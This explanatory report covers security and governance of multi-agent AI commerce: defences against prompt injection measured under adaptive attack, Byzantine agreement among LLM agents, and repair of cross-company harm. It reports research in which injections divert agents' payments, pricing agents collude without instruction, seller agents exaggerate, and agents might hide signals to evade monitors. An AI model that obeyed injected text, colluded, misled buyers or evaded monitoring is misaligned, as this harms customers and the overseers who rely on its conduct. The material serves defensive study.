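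Defences that restrict actions did better. DRIFT, which compares each action with a plan made from the user's request, let 6.4% of adaptive attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini, but it lowered task success by 18 percentage points. ROPE, which blocks sensitive values that came from outside, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request while lowering task success by at most 7 points. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

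CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it lost the most task success on four of the five models. Earlier results were more favourable. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. One likely reason for the difference is that the designers used o3, a stronger model than several that Ma and colleagues used, which matters because the planner has to write a correct program before seeing any data.

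CaMeL also needs detailed security rules for each kind of work. Earlier researchers found that it completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a harder set involving shopping, software projects and daily errands. The success rate of attacks against it was also zero, which shows why security figures mean little without task completion figures.

An agent can leak information indirectly even when its rules are correct. Suppose the buying agent asks a supplier for a discount only when a rival is cheaper. No rival quote leaves the company, but the supplier can infer from the request that a cheaper one exists. The CaMeL paper demonstrates leaks of this general kind in its own system.

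Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get round it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one hand-written attack, and they say the result does not establish that such defences will hold. With GPT-4o-mini, the automated attacker in *AutoDojo* succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time. On AgentDyn, both models tested completed less than 7% of their tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

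### Fewer successes or smaller losses

Filters and special training reduce how often an injection works. In *SecPO* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on attacks that adapt to it, and the model remained about as useful as before. Three other adaptive attacks succeeded between 7.0% and 12.3% of the time after this training, compared with between 84.6% and 95.1% under an earlier training method.

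A low attack success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying, as a seller in an open federation can by sending a hundred quotes under different names. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Other defences limit what happens after an injection works. If the company receives n hostile messages, each has a probability p of taking control of the buying agent, and each takeover costs L on average, the expected loss is

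n × p × L

If the company receives 200 hostile quotes a year and 5% of them succeed, at $20,000 each, it loses an average of $200,000 a year. A filter that halves the success rate saves $100,000, unless attackers respond by sending twice as many quotes. If the payment system instead limits each loss to $500, the expected annual loss falls to $5,000. A limit of $2,000 a month on all payments to new sellers caps the loss from those payments at $24,000 a year, no matter how many quotes arrive or how often the injections work.

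Spending limits don't protect secrets. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rule for riskier uses that bars any agent from having private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to contact outsiders all at once. The company could give each supplier's quote to a separate reader that can't see the other quotes or send messages. Each reader would return only the fields on the form, and the company would delete the reader's memory afterwards, so a hostile quote could neither reveal a rival's price nor affect next week's order. Ordinary software could then compare the prices.

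This makes the buying agent less flexible. For example, it would miss an offer of free installation in a supplier's covering letter unless the form had a field for that. The company can send such letters to an employee, as long as they are rare enough that the employee reads them.

A filter is optional under the test for a mandatory safeguard if these limits hold, because an injection that gets past it can do only limited harm. The filter cannot replace the limits, since without them one successful injection could cause a serious loss. It is still worth having if it removes many attacks without discarding too many honest quotes.

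### What the company can do alone

Most defences against injection stay in the company's hands as access widens, because the harm occurs when its own agent acts.

| Measure | Can the company impose it alone? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or specially trained model | Yes | Nothing |
| Reader with no tools | Yes | Nothing |
| Origin labels within its own software | Yes | Nothing |
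| Permission checks and spending limits | Yes | Nothing |
| Fixed message schema | Partly | Suppliers fill in the form, or the company's reader does it for them |
| Signed tools | Partly | Publishers sign, and the company rejects unsigned tools |
| Labels that follow data between companies | No | Every agent that passes on the data keeps its labels |

Labels that cross company boundaries would let the buying agent see that a delivery date in a supplier's quote originated on an anonymous web page. They would also carry a sender's limits along with its message. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea, which they call a Guard. It checks whether a participant has authority over the subject of its message, and it can let later agents use the message as information while forbidding them to treat it as permission.

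In 195 pairs of finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the Guard reduced local attack success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that led to harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. On ANP, 92.9% of the content attacks still succeeded locally, but none led to harm. The share of pairs in which both tasks ran to the end fell from 99.8% to 95.1% on average, and to 76.7% for attacks on BCS that used false claims about an agent's abilities.

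The researchers controlled the software around every agent in these tests, so they could keep the restrictions attached. Members of a closed federation could agree to run such checks and audit one another. In an open federation, a hostile agent can remove a label or invent a more favorable one before passing the message on. The company should therefore treat everything a stranger sends as coming from that stranger, whatever origin the label lists.

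## Can group decisions and markets survive members who lie or collude?

A group of agents can still reach a shared decision if fewer than a third of them lie and ordinary software runs the vote. Markets have no comparable guarantee, because sellers can keep prices high together even when they all tell the truth and follow every rule.

Suppose the company and its twelve suppliers, which also trade with one another, each keep a copy of a shared record of orders so that nobody can sell the same forty servers twice. When two orders for the same servers arrive at almost the same moment, every honest member's copy must list the same one first. A dishonest member can try to prevent this by telling half the group that one order came first and the other half the opposite. Computer scientists call the task of settling on one answer despite dishonest members Byzantine agreement.

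### How many liars can a group tolerate?

If f members may lie, the total number of members n has to satisfy

n ≥ 3f + 1

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the conditions for this classical result: every member can message every other member, messages arrive reliably and on schedule, and recipients know who sent them. If members can also show one another signed messages as proof of who said what, the group can tolerate more liars, but only while messages arrive within a known time. The internet doesn't guarantee this. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that a group facing unpredictable delays needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, even with signatures.

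In the internet case, a member cannot wait to hear from all n members, because the f liars may never reply, so it has to decide after n − f replies. If the missing replies all belong to honest members with slow connections, then f of the replies it has are from liars and only n − 2f are honest. The honest replies have to outnumber the lies, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means that n must be greater than 3f.

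A group of thirteen can tolerate four dishonest members, since 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. If the dishonest side adds a fifth identity, the group has fourteen members but needs 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 to tolerate five. The nine honest members may still agree, but agreement is no longer guaranteed because a skilful attacker can prevent it.

The bound therefore helps only a group that controls its membership, as a closed federation can by vetting each new member. In an open federation, an attacker may be able to add enough dishonest identities to exceed the bound for very little money. Public blockchains address this by weighting votes by computing power or deposited money, so an attacker has to pay for voting power.

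### Language models as voters

The theorem promises only that a suitable procedure exists. A group of language models that simply talk until they agree is not following one.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round the agents proposed numbers, explained themselves and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if every agent ended with the same number and at least one agent had started with that number. With no liars in the group, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that liars might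 be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four disruptive agents to eight honest ones, and one was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. In the joint order record, such a failure would leave orders unconfirmed instead of confirming false ones. That is safer for the company's money, but it lets any single member block everyone's business. The disruptive agents had to send the same message to all their peers, so the test was easier than the classical problem.

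Anand and Pappas found a similar weakness and a remedy. They added liars that pushed the number towards the extremes to a group of fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Fifteen honest members can in theory tolerate seven liars. With two liars, the agents agreed in one of ten trials at the standard setting, and with six they failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The researchers then had ordinary software discard the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, removing as many from each end as there were liars. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. It was 100% in a further test where the software assumed six liars and there were none, two or four, so a federation needs to know only an upper limit on the number of liars. But the liars did not know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could propose values inside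 the honest range.

Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may do better. The company can already have each member's agent propose an entry for the record and use ordinary consensus software, which has been practical since the 1990s, to reach agreement.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

One experiment seems to show that language models can beat the classical bound, which allows two malicious members in a group of seven. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents kept working with six. With all seven agents connected to one another, the group answered 90% of a set of maths questions correctly.

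The paper's appendix shows that the "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest one ran GPT-4o-mini. The prompts told the weaker model to be a helpful assistant and did not tell it to lie. Before any discussion, the seven agents averaged 62.9% correct. If six of the seven had always given wrong answers, the average could not have exceeded 14.3%. Each set had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The result shows that agents can correct each other's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how they handle agents that lie.

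Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent reports its own confidence. In another, software estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, but the company cannot see that activity in a supplier's agent.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an agent that gave poor answers and always claimed complete confidence. Among seven fully connected agents, mostly running GPT-5 or GPT-4o, one such agent reduced average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions from 69.0% to 14.3%. In the paper's own method, each agent scores the answers it receives, ignores the senders' claims about themselves and discards the worst answers. With this method, average accuracy was 69.5% despite the bad agent.

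They repeated the comparison on competition maths with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when they relied on reported confidence, and to 93% when they scored the answers themselves. All four had been right before the discussion, so it could only lower their accuracy. Scoring the answers also takes many model calls, with seven agents needing 91 for six rounds of scoring and revision. The tests covered only groups of seven or nine and one style of attack, and self-scoring fails if an agent is so sure of a wrong answer that it rejects the right ones.

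| Experiment | What the agents had to settle | Could an agent check it alone? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Any number from 0 to 50 | No, there was no right answer | 41.6% success without liars |
| Anand and Pappas | Any whole number from 0 to 50 | No, there was no right answer | Frequent failure, nearly 100% success with a filter |
| Zheng and colleagues | Maths, safety and common-sense questions | Often | The group often corrected weaker members |
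| Lee and colleagues | Maths and common-sense questions | Often | False confidence ruined one method but not the other |

These results are consistent because the bound applies when honest members have only other members' reports to rely on. An agent that can work out the answer itself doesn't need a majority, and it can still get a sum right when six others lie about it. In the server federation, any agent can check the total on an invoice, but it can't determine by reasoning alone which of two orders came first.

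### Agreement and truth

A perfect agreement procedure can still record a falsehood, because it ensures only that the copies of a record match. If a seller reports that it delivered forty servers on 3 May, all thirteen copies could show the delivery even if the servers never left the warehouse.

Honest members can also be wrong together. If all nine run the same model and it misreads a clause in the federation's agreement, the wrong reading wins by nine votes to four. The bound doesn't protect against this because it assumes most members are sound. A vote should therefore not release a large payment without evidence from outside the group, such as a carrier's delivery record.

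### Overuse of shared resources

Members can harm the group just by exaggerating what they need. Suppose the company's loading dock has 60 unloading slots a week, and two suppliers each need 40. If the company divides the slots in proportion to requests, honest suppliers get 30 each. But if one asks for 80, it gets 40 and the honest one gets 20, so after a week or two both will exaggerate.

An equal-shares rule removes this incentive. Each supplier gets what it asks for up to an equal share, and any slots left over go to those that want more. Both suppliers then get 30 however much they claim. The rule depends on knowing who the suppliers are, because a supplier that registers under two names gets two shares.

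Agents can also overuse a shared resource when every request is genuine. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a simulated electricity reserve that refills fastest at a medium level and more slowly when low. All four ran the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). Each was told to keep its own electricity supply going and could not talk to the others or see how much they had taken.

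The agents preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they asked for an average of 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, which then hurt the agents' own supply. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents acted as if they valued the future much less than that.

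This was a harsh test, because the agents were not told to protect the reserve and had no way to make a deal. It still fairly represents strangers' agents calling the same free service. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes similar earlier results from GovSim, a simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution in which only a small fraction of models sustained the resource.

### Sellers that keep prices high without a deal

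When sellers match one another's price cuts, whether a cut still pays depends on how much they value future profits. Suppose two sellers each earn $10,000 a week at a high price. By undercutting its rival, a seller could earn $15,000 for one week, but the rival would then cut its own price, and both would earn $6,000 a week from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Undercutting gains $5,000 now and loses $4,000 in every later week, so it does not pay if

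δ ≥ (15,000 − 10,000) / (15,000 − 6,000) ≈ 0.56

Most businesses value a dollar received next week at far more than 56 cents today, so both sellers have good reason to keep the price high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents ran DeepSeek-R1 and repeatedly set prices in a simulated market without being told to collude. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

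| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different goals and unequal information weakened collusion, but different model sizes did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Tests with GPT-5-mini supported the main findings.

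Even with twelve suppliers, perhaps only two or three stock a given server, and that could be few enough to collude. Five sellers are not reliable protection either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 set production quantities rather than prices, and average prices were 12–32% above the competitive benchmark.

Fear of retaliation seems to be part of the reason pricing agents collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, and the agent then charged significantly more. Small changes to a prompt also altered prices substantially, so an operator may cause collusion unintentionally while trying to improve its agent. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically refining the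 agents' prompts made collusion more stable, and the refined prompts also led to collusion in new markets.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. It shows that seller agents can raise prices on their own, but not how often they do so in real trade.

### Manipulation in an agent market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. To test manipulation, the researchers added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injections to some businesses' descriptions.

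The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although an injection disguised as an emergency alert sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulator.

Even without deception, customers' agents running on every model accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting lies, took the first offer every time in some tests. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the value that customers got also fell, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

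Those models are now old, but newer work finds related problems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) measures how much more a seller can charge after adding a marketing cue to its listing. The study's shopping agents responded to only some cues, and they still strongly favoured options that came first.

Sellers' agents may also learn to exaggerate without instructions. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents running five current models wrote descriptions of data tools to attract buyers running Claude Code and Codex. Their prompt mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. Over many rounds, sellers on all five models began to claim more than the tools' original descriptions did and copied the wording of popular competitors. The exaggeration stayed mild with four of the models. The gap between the claims and the sellers' evidence varied about tenfold between models, so the company can infer little about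 one vendor's agent from another's.

*Market Signal Injection* (2026) tested twelve models that set prices and found that a competitor could shift their decisions by changing how market data reached them. Commentary about the market's mood had the largest effect. Larger models were not consistently harder to influence.

### What the rules can do

The federation can build protections against these failures into the way its members trade. Each protection requires someone to see particular data, and participants can still find some way to game it.

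| Measure | Who must see what | How a participant could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | An inspector sees the goods or repeats the calculation | Control the inspector, or the choice of what to inspect |
| Quota | The enforcer sees each member's use and who owns each account | Use several accounts |
| Price for use | The resource's operator sees bookings and payments | Buy up capacity to shut out a rival |
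| Commitment rule | The buyer sees sealed offers first and their contents later | Refuse to open an offer that has become unattractive |
| Delay | The buyer's software sees all offers before ranking any | Use the extra time to coordinate |
| Population monitoring | A monitor sees prices, costs and owners across many deals | Report false costs, or stay just below the alarm level |

Independent verification works best when the seller cannot predict what the inspector will examine. If ten of forty servers are faulty, an inspector who tests four at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one bad machine, but will probably find none if the seller chooses the four.

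Quotas have some experimental support. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents in charge of a simulated fishery for twelve rounds. The agents proposed rules as short computer programs, most often quotas, and voted on them. Software enforced the rules that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% without rules to 75.0% with them. With only 40 runs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could only just feed all five agents, nobody starved in 5% of runs, with or without rules.

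Stored reserves helped more in hard times. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed everyone, so a quota could share out the shortage but not end it. Survival in that version rose from 2.5% to 27.5% when the group started with 100 units in a common fund.

In Rehm's experiment, agents also approved the same rule for expelling a member 8% of the time when the ballot named who would leave immediately, but 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effect. A member that wants to expel a rival could therefore propose a rule that expels it only once a future condition is met. The federation should test proposed rules against likely future situations as well as the present one.

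Enforcement should not depend on members' goodwill. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports an earlier finding that reasoning models avoided paying to punish offenders and left the cost to others. A hard limit in the dock's booking software works without any member volunteering to punish offenders. Such a limit is mandatory if overuse would permanently destroy something, which is not true of unloading slots.

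Charging for slots discourages suppliers from exaggerating, and nobody has to judge what each one needs. If a slot costs $50 whether or not it is used, a supplier that books 40 more than it needs each week wastes $2,000 a week. But a rich supplier may be willing to pay that to keep a small competitor away from the dock.

Commitment rules and delays both reduce the advantage of speed. Suppose each seller has until noon to send a sealed offer, which is a digital fingerprint of its quote combined with a secret random number. After noon, the sellers send their quotes and numbers, and the buyer's software checks that they match the fingerprints and ranks the offers by price. No seller can change its price after seeing a rival's, and the buying agent cannot accept the first offer to arrive because it cannot read any until all are in. A seller that refuses to reveal its offer should lose a deposit.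 Otherwise, it could send several offers and reveal only the one that suits it. These rules do not stop suppliers from agreeing on prices before they send their offers.

### Who watches the whole market?

The company can find some collusion in its own records. If four of the twelve suppliers take turns winning, the winners of forty orders will form a pattern that chance would rarely produce. But the four could divide up customers instead, each quoting low to its own and high to everyone else. Each buyer would then see one supplier regularly beat the rest, as might happen in an honest market. Only someone who can compare quotes across many buyers would notice the collusion.

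Such a monitor should look mainly at prices rather than at what the agents write. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them, and that nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably. Reid and colleagues warn that agents might evade monitoring by hiding signals in their messages. But shortages also raise prices, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. The monitor therefore also needs figures on costs and stock, which the sellers supply and may falsify.

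The monitor also has to prevent sellers from seeing what it learns. Unequal access to past prices weakened collusion in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. If the federation published every quote, buyers could detect collusion more easily, but sellers could also see at once who had undercut the others. A public blockchain that records each payment would have the same drawback unless it concealed the amounts.

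Members of a closed federation can appoint a monitor and require everyone to report to it, but nobody can compel strangers in an open federation to report, so the buying company must rely mostly on its own benchmark price. Refusing quotes more than 10% above the benchmark stops a sudden increase but not a slow one. If sellers gradually raise prices by 22% over a year and the company updates its benchmark every month from recent purchases, no quote will exceed the limit. The company can avoid this by basing the benchmark on component costs or on quotes from sellers outside the federation.

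## Who can trace, stop and repair harm that crosses organisations?

When one of the company's own agents causes harm, the company can search its logs, stop every agent involved and correct the records. It can do only part of this once the harm reaches another organisation. Suppose the company orders forty servers for its data centre, and they arrive at a warehouse the company left last year. The order went from its buying agent to a supplier's selling agent and then to a carrier's booking agent. The company can stop only its buying agent and read only that agent's logs. It cannot make the carrier's truck turn round. If the buying agent had attached a confidential floor plan to the order, the company could not take it back.

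### Tracing the order

All three companies' logs may be accurate and still be impossible to match. The buyer may file the purchase under an order number, the supplier under a customer number and the carrier under a booking number. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They propose a joint record made up of log segments that each organisation keeps and signs, with a shared identity system to show whose agent did what.

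Matching is easier if the buying agent gives the order a transaction identifier and every later message carries it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a suitable format for log entries. Each entry identifies the whole job, the current step and the step that led to it, and records the two agents, the authority used and the outcome. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace the job from step to step even if the three companies' clocks show different times.

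Each member can also make tampering visible by adding to every log entry a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The log's owner could still rewrite the whole chain undetected unless other members hold copies of its fingerprints. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that a recorder combine all the messages from a fixed period under one signed fingerprint and give that fingerprint to every party.

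When the company disputes the delivery, an investigator appointed by the federation asks all three members for the entries with that identifier. The investigator doesn't need the full logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and the agents' intermediate reasoning, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. In Du and Chen's design, the fingerprints form a Merkle tree, in which each fingerprint covers two below it. A member can therefore prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing only that entry and about 20 fingerprints.

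In this case, the company's signed order gives the data centre's address. The supplier's signed shipping request gives the old warehouse's address, and the carrier's entry matches that request. The address therefore changed inside the supplier's system, perhaps because its agent used an old customer file.

Someone has to keep such records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. A closed federation can appoint this operator, but agents run by strangers may not share such a layer.

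### What a signed record cannot show

A signed log entry can be false, just as a signed agent card can, because the signature proves only that the holder of a key signed that text.

A signature also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the supplier leaves out a message, the company can prove the omission only with a signed receipt for that message. If both sides leave it out, or two employees change the address by phone, the log won't show it. Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who relies on the log cannot see influence outside the recorded channel.

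Tracing is sometimes possible even when logs are missing. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses signals in the agents' output to identify which agent wrote each part. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in tests with four to six agents. With all identity information removed, it attributed only 22–24% correctly. The auditor needs a registry to check the signals, so the method would not help with an outsider who isn't in it.

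Even a complete record leaves room for argument about responsibility. Suppose the supplier's agent and the buying agent each sent the carrier the old address. Either message would have misdirected the servers, so correcting just one would have changed nothing. Du and Chen calculate a degree of responsibility for such cases:

responsibility = 1 / (messages that must change + messages held fixed)

Both messages must change to prevent the misdelivery, and the analyst holds no other messages fixed, so each sender's degree of responsibility is 1/2. These degrees are not shares of the cost and need not add up to one.

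Under this method, a party is culpable only if it both caused the harm and broke a duty. The second condition protects honest members. For example, a malicious supplier could program its agent to misbehave whenever the company's order arrives. The order would then be a cause of the harm, but the company would not be culpable because it broke no duty.

To check a finding, the method reruns the incident without the suspect message. The result is exact only if the agents' models and software behave identically each time. Hosted commercial models usually don't, so several reruns are needed to estimate a probability. The supplier would also have to make its agent available for the reruns. In Du and Chen's tests on maths problems, the method cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third of the usual method's. On an earlier benchmark, the best methods named the right agent only 53.5%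 of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

### Stopping agents at three levels

The company can stop its own agents without anyone's consent. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, hard limits on an agent's speed, total resource use and frequency of tool calls. For example, software could pause the buying agent after twenty orders in an hour. The company must also tell suppliers which recent orders to ignore, because pausing the agent does not withdraw messages it has already sent.

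Members of a closed federation can agree to cut off a member. Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated this in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. When the receiving organisation refused all requests from a compromised partner, the share of attacks stopped rose from 37% to 93%. The simulation ran as a single program, so it doesn't reflect how long news of a cut-off takes to reach real members. It also assumes that someone already knows which partner is compromised.

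That knowledge often comes from another organisation. In the July attack, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Reid and colleagues want federation agreements to require members to report incidents to one another and to agree in advance how to respond. A useful report would include the agent's identifier, the affected transactions and the version of any tool involved, so that others can search their own logs. In an open federation, such reports are voluntary.

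Some harm spreads through a service that many federations use. Suppose the company converts suppliers' quotes with a tool from a public registry, and an attacker hides instructions in an update. The registry can withdraw the update and alert everyone who installed it, but copies in other registries remain available, and agents that have already run the tool may have passed its output to partners. Containing the damage could require several registries, marketplaces and identity providers to act together.

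Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought these operators together to build a system for halting and rolling back failures across networks. The parts of such a system exist separately. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, software registries can restore earlier versions, and computer emergency teams already coordinate responses to conventional attacks. But the operators have no forum for agreeing on joint action, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

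### When to halt and who may restart

A circuit breaker that trips too easily can do more damage than the failures it prevents. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a halt would prevent and C the cost of halting. A halt is worthwhile on average if

pL > C

Suppose the federation's monitor checks for trouble every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, or about 88 times a year. If there is one real emergency a year and the monitor catches it, only about 1.1% of alarms are real. If a full halt costs members $5,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000 in a real emergency, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an emergency is above 5%. Slowing all orders might cost $250 and prevent half the loss, so it is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.5%. The federation should therefore slow orders at the first alarm and halt them only if further evidence raises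 the chance of an emergency enough to justify it.

Reid and colleagues also propose graduated responses, from limiting each agent's request rate to pausing the whole system. They want to keep the thresholds that trigger limits on shared resources secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. But honest members may then cross a threshold they don't know about and find it hard to contest the result. An outside auditor could check the secret thresholds on members' behalf.

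The power to halt trading can also be abused. A supplier about to lose a large order could report a false emergency to delay its rival. One safeguard is to let one duty officer pause trading for an hour, but require an officer from another organisation to approve any extension. The members should also keep a signed record of who called each halt and why.

Restarting should require more agreement than stopping, since a premature restart can repeat the harm. Neither the member that caused the problem nor its competitors should decide alone. The federation could require an independent officer to confirm that the members have found the cause, replaced any stolen keys and rechecked waiting orders against current spending limits. The federation should then admit small orders first, because agents that queued requests during the pause might otherwise send them all at once.

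### Repairing a bad deal

Mistakes are easiest to repair before the deal is final. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms before committing. If those terms include the delivery address, ordinary software can compare the two statements and hold the order when they differ. This would not have caught the misdelivered servers if the selling agent had confirmed the right address and changed it afterwards, so the address on the carrier's booking also needs to be checked against the agreed one.

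A **clearance period**, or cooling-off period, gives people time to spot a mistake, but it can also let the buyer exploit a fall in price. If the buyer has a day to cancel a $200,000 order and the market price falls by 5% in that time, the buyer can cancel, reorder and save $10,000 at the supplier's expense. The agreement could include a cancellation fee or allow cancellation only for a documented error.

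In **escrow**, a third party holds the buyer's money, and the agreement must set the conditions for releasing it, such as a carrier's delivery record followed by a successful test. These conditions must also protect the seller from a buyer who falsely denies receiving the servers. Escrow secures only the price, so if the delay leaves the data centre idle for a month, the company has to recover that loss in another way.

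Once the supplier has shipped the goods, cancelling the order requires a second transaction to reverse the effects of the first. Somebody has to collect the servers, pay the carrier and compensate any subcontractors. Disclosing data is harder to undo, because the company can demand that the supplier delete the floor plan but cannot verify that no copy remains. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders while separate software inserts only the real values that the recipient is allowed to see.

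If the parties cannot agree, they can go to **arbitration**, in which a private decision-maker issues a binding award. IETF's *ADP* (2025), an internet draft, not an adopted standard, describes how agents could file claims with a dispute service and receive signed, machine-readable awards. Even if filing is quick, gathering evidence and deciding a contested case can take time.

**Insurance** pays for a loss without reversing it. If one order in 500 leads to an unrecoverable loss of $20,000, the average loss is $40 per order, so the premium must be higher. An insurer can spread the cost of independent mistakes across many customers. This is harder if 1,000 customers use the same agent and one faulty update costs each of them $20,000 on the same day, for a total of $20 million. The company should also check whether its policy covers payments that its own agent authorised, since an insurer might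 treat them as voluntary.

### The Legal Context Protocol

An arbitrator needs to know what the parties agreed. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open standard for recording the terms that applied to a deal between agents. The American Arbitration Association launched it in June with the technology company Integra Ledger and founding contributors including Google and IBM, according to the association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

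Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* specifies that a seller publishes one small file at a fixed place on its website. The file's only required field is a link to a downloadable copy of the seller's terms. Everything else is optional, and the protocol sorts the options into four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What can remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as consent | Which version of the terms applied |
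| 2. Provable | A fingerprint of the terms | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3. Signed | The buyer's signature on that fingerprint | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4. Integrated | Links to a dispute process, governing law, returns or escrow | Whether the losing side can pay |

Suppose a seller's terms allow returns for thirty days, and after a dispute begins the seller replaces them with terms that allow only three days. At level 2, the company can compute the fingerprint of its saved copy and show that it matches the one recorded with the payment. If the company kept no copy, the fingerprint is of little use, because nobody can reconstruct the terms from it.

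The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable, and does not block or slow a transaction. The association's podcast page, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports instead that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. A buyer's own policy could require such a pause, but the association's account is the better guide to what the protocol itself does.

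Arbitration costs too much for a dispute over a faulty $30 cable. For frequent small deals, *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol suggests software that compares what a seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. For larger deals, awards under the association's commercial rules are enforceable in more than 170 countries, according to the protocol's promoters, but an award is of little use if nobody can find the seller.

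There is little evidence yet of how the protocol works in practice. The association's introduction names its supporters but reports no transactions or disputes that have used the protocol. The association is preparing for such disputes. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes a group of 37 lawyers who will study automated transactions, among other subjects.

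### Who answers for an agent's promise?

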